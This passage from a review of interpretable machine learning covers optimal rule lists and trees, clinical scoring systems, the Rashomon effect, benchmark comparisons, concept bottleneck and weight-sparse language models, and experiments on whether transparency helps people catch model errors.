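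Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and misclassifies 20% of cases, so R = 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. CORELS then reaches a two-rule beginning that already misclassifies 22% of all cases. Later rules can't correct these errors, because the first rule that applies to a case determines its prediction. Every list with this beginning therefore has an R of at least 0.22 + 0.02 = 0.24. CORELS discards all of these lists, including 912,576 with five rules, without evaluating them.

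*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the paper that introduced CORELS, describes two more shortcuts. The program rejects any rule that covers too few cases to offset its penalty by improving accuracy. When two beginnings cover exactly the same cases, the program continues only the more accurate one. Once no beginnings remain, the best list found must be optimal. In the paper's experiments, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and needed about ten minutes to prove that no other list was better.

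Trees are harder because they branch. GOSDT breaks the task into subproblems, each of which is to find a good subtree for one group of cases. Asking "over 65?" and then "fever?" produces some of the same groups as asking the questions in the opposite order. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) explains that GOSDT detects these repeated groups and processes each only once. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the best possible R for every group, and it tightens the limits for larger groups as those for smaller groups tighten. When the two limits for the whole dataset meet, GOSDT has the optimal tree.

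Both programs require yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn age into questions such as "over 65?". *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT by taking guesses from a boosted-tree model, but the strength of the proof of optimality then depends on how good the guesses are. A model is also optimal only for the training data and the chosen λ. An optimal rule list trained on the 1990s pneumonia records could still treat asthma as protective.

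### Scoring systems

*Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* explains that most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions. Hospitals therefore have to look for them with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Long recordings need equipment and trained staff that not every hospital has. The 2HELPS2B score, whose name is a mnemonic for its six items, estimates a patient's seizure risk and can help doctors decide how long to keep recording.

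| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 Hz (2H) | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges, sharp waves typical of epilepsy (E) | 1 |
| Rhythmic or repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both (L) | 1 |
| "Plus" features, such as fast or sharp activity on top of another pattern (P) | 1 |
| An earlier seizure (S) | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges (2B) | 2 |

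The total converts to a probability with the same formula that additive models use, after subtracting 3:

Pr(seizure) = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | about 95% |

A patient with an earlier seizure and epileptiform discharges has 2 points and a seizure risk of 27%. If brief rhythmic discharges then appear on the EEG, the total rises to 4 and the risk to 73%. Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7.

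2HELPS2B is a very small additive model with whole-number weights. Its designers used a program that searches directly for small whole numbers and penalises every item included, rather than rounding off the weights of a logistic regression, which can make it less accurate. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* reports that several studies have validated the score in critically ill patients and people with acute brain injuries. But a specialist still has to recognise the patterns in the recording, and the score doesn't make that step more transparent.

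### The Rashomon set

Six items may seem too few to compete with a black box that can combine hundreds. The main theoretical reason to expect that they sometimes can is the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman, a statistician, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For most datasets there are many different models that predict about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of them:

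{ f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models being considered, f* is the best of them, and ε is the loss of accuracy the user will tolerate. If the best model is wrong in 15% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model in F with an error of up to 16% is in the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of F that is in this set.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a geometric version of the argument, in which each possible model is a point and similar models are close together. A large Rashomon set may contain a ball of models around some complicated one. If simple models are spread densely enough that every complicated model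 has one within the ball's radius, the ball contains a simple model, which is therefore nearly as accurate as the best model.

The argument requires that simple models can closely approximate complicated ones and that the set of good models is large. Noise in the outcomes helps make the set large. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model can predict the difference from the records. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains how noise has this effect. Noise makes a model's measured accuracy vary more from one sample to the next, so complicated models are more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts who test their models on fresh data then move to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models is good. The paper proves the last step under specific assumptions about decision trees, and it measures the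 share of good models for trees and linear models on 19 datasets.

It is usually impossible to measure the Rashomon set of a large class such as neural networks. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* proposes an indirect test. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the set may be large, and a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile. The test is a sensible way to decide where to focus effort, but it doesn't prove that the set is large, because all the methods could share the same weakness.

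When the class of models is small, a program can find all the equally accurate ones. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to do this. A hospital could then choose a rule list that doesn't treat asthma as protective, if there is one.

### Comparisons on tabular data

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and considers a smooth trade-off between them atypical of data with meaningful features. Early comparisons seemed to support this. On the pneumonia data, the additive model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. On hospital readmissions, it had 0.783, against 0.784 for boosted trees. Nori and colleagues found that the EBM matched or beat LightGBM on all five datasets they tried in 2019, but they ran every program with its default settings. On credit-card fraud,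 LightGBM had an AUC of 0.685 and logistic regression had 0.979, which looks more like the result of a bad setting than a limit of boosted trees.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tuned each program on 51 datasets, which they chose by hand from 1,053. They tried up to 200 configurations of each program beyond its default, and also combined its best configurations into one predictor. They rated the results with Elo scores, as in chess. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings has 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

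| Model | Readable | Default settings | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (a neural network) | no | 1246 | 1569 |
| LightGBM | no | 1206 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | no | 1432 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | no | 1229 | 1446 |
| EBM | yes | 1202 | 1292 |
| Random forest | no | 1000 | 1201 |
| Linear model | yes | 856 | 919 |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM score about the same, much as Nori and colleagues found. Tuning adds 326 points to LightGBM and 90 to the EBM. With the resulting gap of 240 points, LightGBM should win on about four datasets in five. So the black boxes have an advantage, and comparisons at default settings understate it.

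Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the best method's error was than a given model's on each dataset. On average, it was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. On a dataset where the EBM has an AUC of 0.850, those averages would put LightGBM at about 0.860 and the best method at 0.872. A hospital might well accept that loss of accuracy to have a model that its doctors can inspect and correct. The best method's error was 30.6% lower than the linear model's on average, so anyone who judges readable models by linear regression will overestimate how much accuracy they sacrifice.

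*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* supports this last point with a comparison of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the rankings varied so much between datasets that the researchers could not predict the winner from the properties of the data. Methods restricted to small models also took considerably longer to train.

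On some datasets, transparency doesn't reduce accuracy. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart-attack survey, the EBM and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.843, the best of the ten models had 0.844, and even logistic regression reached 0.8405, as expected from the Rashomon argument for noisy data. The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Two of the original survey items, including an earlier diagnosis of heart disease, were largely consequences of being a heart patient. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the spread between the models. The models predicted whether people remembered having a heart attack, so the study doesn't show how well any of them would predict future ones.

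Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a table of known cases and a set of new ones, it predicts the new outcomes without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that such models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives TabPFN an average score of 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. Tuned boosted trees already outperform EBMs on most datasets, so the accuracy gap between readable models and the best alternatives has probably widened where tabular foundation models work well.

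Hospital data may be an exception. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on eight clinical datasets. TabPFN-3 did better on four, including small ones on diabetes and heart disease, and XGBoost did better on the other four. The largest differences were on two big collections of intensive-care records, where XGBoost led by 0.819 to 0.792 and by 0.792 to 0.759. In the heart-attack survey, an older version, TabPFN v2, came last of the ten models, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to having to limit it to small samples of 10,000 records. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) names versions 3 and 3.5 as the latest, so the survey result is weak evidence about current models. The EBM was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL, the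 strongest foundation model in the study, took more than 19 minutes.

### Images, sound and text

Additive models fail when an outcome depends on many features at once. For example, suppose an alarm should sound if an odd number of three switches are on. Knowing one or two of the switches doesn't help predict the alarm, so an EBM with curves and pairs can do no better than guess. A decision tree can solve the problem with eight end points, but with twenty switches it would need over a million. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such high-order interactions, and that deep neural networks generally do best when there is plenty of data.

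Images are an extreme case because a pixel, unlike a column called "temperature" in patient records, has no fixed meaning. If a photographer moves the camera slightly, the cat's ear lands on different pixels, so a curve for the brightness of one pixel would be readable but uninformative. The same is true of a single instant in a sound recording. Words do have meanings, but an additive model that weighs them one by one ignores their order and treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" alike.

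The Rashomon argument is also weaker here. People rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a cat, so the outcomes contain little noise, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* concedes that the effect may be smaller for such problems. The benchmark results don't apply either, because Erickson and colleagues deliberately excluded data derived from images, text and sound. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She argues only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

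Developers can split the task into finding features and weighing them. In the pneumonia records, features such as "lung collapse" and "pleural effusion" came from chest X-rays. If a neural network rather than a radiologist identifies these findings, readers can still see how an additive model weighs them, though nobody can follow how the network found them. Concept bottlenecks, which force a network's information through a layer of named concepts, split the task the same way.

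## Can language models be built to be readable?

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described a simple way to add a concept bottleneck to an ordinary neural network. They resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron to match people's labels for its concept. Researchers have since tried the same with language models, and others have tried to make a language model's individual weights readable.

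### Correcting one concept

A bottleneck model has two stages:

concepts = g(image)

prediction = f(concepts)

In one of Koh and colleagues' tasks, the model graded arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. It used ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second stage is

severity = 0.2 + 0.8 × (bone spurs) + 0.6 × (narrowing)

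and that the first stage scores an X-ray 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing. The predicted severity is 0.2 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.4. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, and the prediction falls to 0.8. She can work out the effect of her correction in advance without knowing anything about the first stage.

Koh and colleagues actually used a small neural network as the second stage for X-rays. When they replaced it with a linear formula like this one, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

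They trained the two stages in three ways:

- *Independently.* The first stage learns to predict the concepts from images. The second learns to predict the outcome from the concept values that experts recorded.
- *Sequentially.* The first stage learns as before, and the second then learns from the first stage's scores, including its mistakes.
- *Jointly.* Both stages learn at once, by minimising (error in the outcome) + λ × (error in the concepts). A small λ gives priority to the outcome.

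On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, it misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% for the independently trained model. The researchers then simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This estimate is optimistic, because a real radiologist would sometimes correct a score wrongly.

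### Leakage

Concept scores are often real numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that Koh and colleagues passed real numbers to the second stage. Such a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose swollen knees tend to have severe arthritis, but swelling is not on the list of concepts. A jointly trained network could score a small bone spur as 1.0 in a normal knee and 1.2 in a swollen one. A radiologist would read both scores as "small spur", but the second stage could use the extra 0.2 as a sign of swelling.

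Leakage can cause corrections to make predictions worse. If the radiologist replaces 1.2 with the true value of 1, she also deletes the information about swelling. Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model jointly with a λ of only 0.01 and found that inserting the true concepts slightly increased its error. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports a similar problem on another dataset, where standard bottleneck models were very accurate but correcting their concepts didn't help.

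*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. This result comes from post-hoc explanation methods, which have reliability problems, so the failed corrections are probably better evidence.

One fix is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage receives it. This removes the extra 0.2, but also any legitimate information about how severe or uncertain a finding is. Another is to train the two stages independently, so the second learns only from true concept values and cannot learn a hidden code. The independently trained bird model's error rate was about four percentage points higher than the joint model's, though some of the joint model's advantage may have come from leakage.

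*Chat-CBM* instead gives the concepts to a language model, which makes the final prediction. It was more accurate than a bottleneck with rounded scores, and corrections worked. However, a black box performs the step that the bottleneck was supposed to make readable.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built bottleneck models for two tasks, sorting texts into classes and writing new text. Labelling concepts by hand would take far too long for hundreds of thousands of texts, so they automated it. The procedure for sorting texts has five steps:

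1. ChatGPT lists concepts that are typical of each class. For Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative, the researchers collected 248 concepts, including "Overpriced" and "Amazing flavors".
2. A small model that measures similarity in meaning scores every text on every concept. Asking a large language model instead would have taken about 267 million queries for the largest dataset.
3. A program sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
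4. The network learns to reproduce these scores in its bottleneck layer.
5. A linear layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, learns to predict the class from the concepts.

The table gives the accuracy of models based on RoBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards.

| Dataset | Ordinary black box | Bottleneck without step 3 | Bottleneck with step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
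| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

Step 3 nearly closes the gap, but it uses the correct answer to set the concept scores. If a negative review praises the lobster, the training score for "Amazing flavors" is still zero, because that concept belongs to the positive class. The concept neurons therefore partly learn whether a review is positive or negative, which is very close to leakage.

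Sun and colleagues paid people to rate how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated its neuron most strongly. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an approach based on earlier methods. But these texts are likely to be the clearest examples of the concept, so the ratings are little evidence of what a middling activation means.

The readable layer makes the model easy to edit. When the researchers deleted "Overpriced" from it, the model's classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about the price, so the deletion mostly affected the reviews it should have.

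Writing text through a bottleneck is harder, because knowing that an article is about sport isn't enough to predict its next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added an unreadable layer beside the concept layer, and both feed into the output. Koh and colleagues had already warned about such side channels. If the side layer also carries information about sport, changing the "sport" concept may not change the text.

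To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the concept from the side layer's output, while training the side layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform. They tested the model by turning one concept neuron up, setting the others to zero and checking whether the model wrote about the chosen topic. With four news topics, it did so 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training. With DBpedia's 14 topics, the rates were 76% and 21%.

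The text also became less fluent on three of the four datasets, judging by perplexity, which is higher when the text is less probable according to another language model. On Yelp reviews, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 13.0. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because the perplexity of disfluent text can reach about 500.

The models that generated text were versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and the tests used only the datasets' own labels as concepts, at most 14 of them. A reader can check which news topic is active, but the rest of the wording depends on the side layer. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds that these models are specific to one task and have their bottleneck only at the last layer. A reader therefore cannot see how the network recognised that a text was about sport.

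### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has built a concept layer into a general-purpose language model. According to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, Guide Labs' chief executive is Julius Adebayo, who co-wrote the sanity checks that Guided Backpropagation failed. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model can trace any word it generates to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data. The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and says it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

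Guide Labs also says that suppressing a concept can prevent a harmful answer without retraining. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosives. In June, its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claimed that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased training compute a thousandfold. All of these results come from the company itself.

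Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the concept layer as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The software suggests a weaker claim. *Steerling-8B Demo*, an online demonstration, describes the model's internal state as a combination of "known" and "unknown" concepts, and the Guide Labs software page lists a small correction term as well. In outline:

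internal state = known concepts + unknown concepts + correction

The unknown concepts are presumably those that nobody named before training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model was never explicitly trained to learn, such as British spelling and broken Unicode characters. Researchers have to work out what these mean after training, much as they do with an ordinary network.

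There has been little outside scrutiny. The engineer at Classmethod ran the 8.4-billion-parameter model on a local computer, so it is available for testing, but did not check it systematically. One objection, in a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, is that training the concept layer to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no effect on its decisions, but the post includes no experiment.

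Guide Labs' suppression examples count against this objection, but the company chose them itself. An outsider could take a random sample of outputs, suppress the concepts that supposedly caused each one and record how often the output changes. It would also help to know how much of a typical prediction comes from the unknown concepts and the correction. Repeating the company's comparison of different training methods would be harder, because the release doesn't include the training code.

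### Weight-sparse transformers

A concept layer leaves the network in front of it opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make an entire language model readable. They used transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. In an ordinary or "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with thousands of others and often takes part in unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers with almost every weight set to zero, using Python code as the training data.

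After each training step, their program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It begins with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is left.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task alone:

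1. A program attaches an on-off switch to every node, which is roughly a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers.
2. If a switch is off, the program freezes that node at its average value over the training data, so the node no longer responds to the input.
3. The program adjusts the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that is still on.
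4. It settles on the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The researchers also tried freezing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network running. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer has an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text. It uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not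 used for this task.

A second circuit decides whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If two opening brackets count as 1 each and all other tokens as 0, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.02 after 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A successful prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, and few of the post-hoc explanations in earlier sections have passed such a test.

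At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because chips are faster at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on those blocks, and about 60 trillion on everything else, including scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method will not produce a readable frontier model.

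The faithfulness of the circuits is also disputed. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the full model's computation. Freezing nodes at their average can hide such a mismatch, because the full model may depend on variation that freezing removes. A stricter test requires that a node outside the circuit can take any value it has during normal operation without affecting the task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard.

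They have also begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with layers that translate between its internal values and those of a dense model. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model, the dense model's answer also changed. They tried this on two tasks and call the results preliminary. It may also be possible to find small circuits without sparse training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that they could trace circuits through the neurons of ordinary models.

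### A million readable parts

| Model | What a person can read | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, sorting texts | up to 476 concepts and their weights in the last layer | up to 560,000 training texts |
| Sun and colleagues, writing texts | up to 14 concepts | 8 billion parameters |
| Steerling-8B | thousands of concepts near the output, according to Guide Labs | 8.4 billion parameters |
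| Gao and colleagues | single weights, and the circuit for one simple task | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |

None of these models is close to the frontier models of late 2026. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Steerling-8B has about a twentieth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and its first release did not include a version trained to follow instructions.

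Larger models are also harder to read, as Lipton observed of linear models and decision trees. When Leo Gao (2025) announced the sparse models on a forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could extend to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Gao and colleagues took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand. Their quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. At nine connections a day, one person would need about 3,000 years to interpret ten million weights, and would end up with ten million descriptions, which nobody could hold in mind at once.

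The usual reply is that nobody needs to read a whole large model. People can search it for the part that concerns them and check that part separately, as Sun and colleagues did with "Overpriced" and Caruana and colleagues suggested for their larger additive model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a program could do the reading. For each weight, the program sets the weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. The program then tests each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies:

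recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those words repaired all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired none. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies repairs at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%. The rule also may not apply to more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would meet both thresholds without explaining anything.

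The researchers then repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the sparse models' predictions passed reliably. Pass rates differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but they were always higher for the sparse models.

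So an automatic audit of single weights is possible, but for now it leaves most of the nonzero weights unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of weights in a sparse model can be explained. This is true but not very reassuring, because the model computes only with the nonzero ones. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and they rarely refer to more than two or three neighbouring words. A weight that responds to a whole sentence would therefore count as unexplained even if its role were simple.

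Combinations of weights can be readable too. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and the program found separate rules for its nine input weights, some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. Together, these rules explain the neuron well, but a reader still has to combine them, which gets harder as more weights interact.

The reply works best when somebody knows what to look for. If a language model had a concept for "penicillin allergy", a doctor could check whether the concept was active for a patient, switch it off and see whether the recommendation changed. Ruling something out is much harder. To show that no other part of the model can override the allergy concept, an auditor would have to examine every part that affects the recommendation and how those parts combine.

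## Do people catch more errors with a transparent model?

A hospital that installs a readable model expects its doctors to work better with it than with a black box. Whether they do depends on what they need from it:

- *Predicting the output.* A doctor can tell in advance what the model will recommend for a patient.
- *Knowing when to follow it.* On ordinary cases, she relies on the model as much as its accuracy deserves.
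- *Noticing mistakes.* She spots the unusual case where the model is badly wrong.
- *Contesting a decision.* A patient, or someone whom an office has refused a loan or a benefit, can show that the decision was wrong and get it changed.

Lipton's and Weld's criteria for transparency concern only the first ability. In experiments, people who have it often lack the others.

### Predicting the output

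Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and, with one exception, the same prediction. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and people saw either its formula or just its result. The short formula was

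price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict before seeing its prediction. Those with the short formula guessed much better than everyone else, by about 0.9 standard deviations as estimated from the published test statistics. Those with the eight-fact formula did worst, even though eight terms is very few for a machine learning model.

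Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested 168 education workers and 168 property workers on models from their own fields. The education workers predicted whether a model would expect a particular student to fail, and the property workers predicted whether a model would value a house at $645,000 or more. Each person used one readable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one random forest, with or without a SHAP explanation. People were no better at predicting the readable models' outputs, or at naming their most important features, than they were with the random forests.

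The black boxes in this study were partly explained, because everyone received a ranking of the features by importance. Each person did each task only once per model. Still, the results show that people can misread a readable model. In the housing survey, 71 of 84 people with the linear formula named the house's grade as the most important feature. People with the decision tree mostly split between three features, which received 30, 24 and 20 votes. Bell and colleagues found that many chose the question at the top of the tree, or one at the bottom, although the instructions had told them which feature mattered most.

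### Following the model and noticing its mistakes

On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. Seeing the short formula didn't make them do this. Their estimates were as far from the model's, on average, as those of people with the opaque eight-fact model. In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the model after making an estimate of their own:

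weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.25. This measure didn't differ significantly between the two groups either.

The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so the researchers tested whether people notice its mistakes by inventing a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The short formula prices this flat at $1,516,000, but with one bathroom the price would be $816,000. People without a model gave lower estimates for the odd flat than people with one. Among those with a model, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. The table shows the size of this harm in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

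| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Harm from seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before meeting the model | none |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction first | 0.4 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | none |

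The harm is modest, but it appeared in three separate groups of people, and the researchers had predicted it before the second experiment. For a less extreme flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with the formula departed from the model's price about as much as the others did, but their own estimates were less accurate.

### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in a visible formula distract people from the flat itself, so they overlook its strange layout. They also considered that, in the first two experiments, people with the short formula could work out the inflated price themselves, which may have influenced their own estimate. People with an opaque model tended to assume it would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower figure. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the harm remained, so this second cause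 can't be the whole explanation.

The warning in the fourth experiment eliminated the harm, as one would expect if people had overlooked the layout. But "overload" may be too strong, since this experiment used only the short formula, which has three numbers. The formula may also have made the price more convincing, and the experiments don't separate this effect from distraction. Weld cites a finding by the psychologist Derek Koehler that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think it's more likely to be true.

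The case for overload is stronger when there is more to read. In the first two experiments, people who could see the eight-fact formula made the worst price estimates and the worst guesses about the model, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. In the education survey by Bell and colleagues, 41 of 77 people with the linear formula reported being confused, compared with 14 of 69 with the plain black box. Confused people were much worse at predicting the outputs, except when they had the plain black box. People who weren't confused did best, so the extra information may help those who can use it. Some people may also have felt confused because they found the task hard.

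The remedies all direct attention back to the case:

- *Warn about unusual cases.* This worked in the fourth experiment, where the researchers knew which flats were odd. In practice, a separate program would have to detect them.
- *Ask for the person's own estimate first.* In the third experiment, people priced all the flats before they met the model, and the formula then did no harm.
- *Make people stop and think.* *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that interfaces designed to force deliberate thought reduce overreliance, but at a cost in usability.
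- *Hide the formula until someone asks for it.* Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

With the first two remedies, people who could see the formula did about as well on the odd flat as people who couldn't, so transparency no longer hurt but still didn't help them catch this error. A warning about unusual inputs works just as well with a black box.

### Doctors and other experts

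Doctors know far more about patients than most people know about New York flats, so they may recognise a bad recommendation more easily. Few experiments test this. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 5% of evaluations of explanation methods involve real users doing their real tasks. Most evaluations with doctors test explanations of black boxes, so they are only indirect evidence about transparent models.

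*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a readable model. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin growths, some of them melanomas, using a concept bottleneck model. They could see concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" and correct each one with a slider. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs. In a parallel study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that was either 99% or 81% accurate.

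Readable concepts brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and their trust was sometimes misplaced. Koh and colleagues' simulated expert corrected every concept it was given and made no mistakes. Five of Furby and colleagues' twelve doctors made no corrections. The other seven made 93, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Every doctor had the concepts and sliders, so the study cannot show how they would have done without them. Corrections may work better when the user knows the right answer. Furby and colleagues describe a document recommendation system whose accuracy rose by 20–47% when users corrected the topics it had inferred for them.

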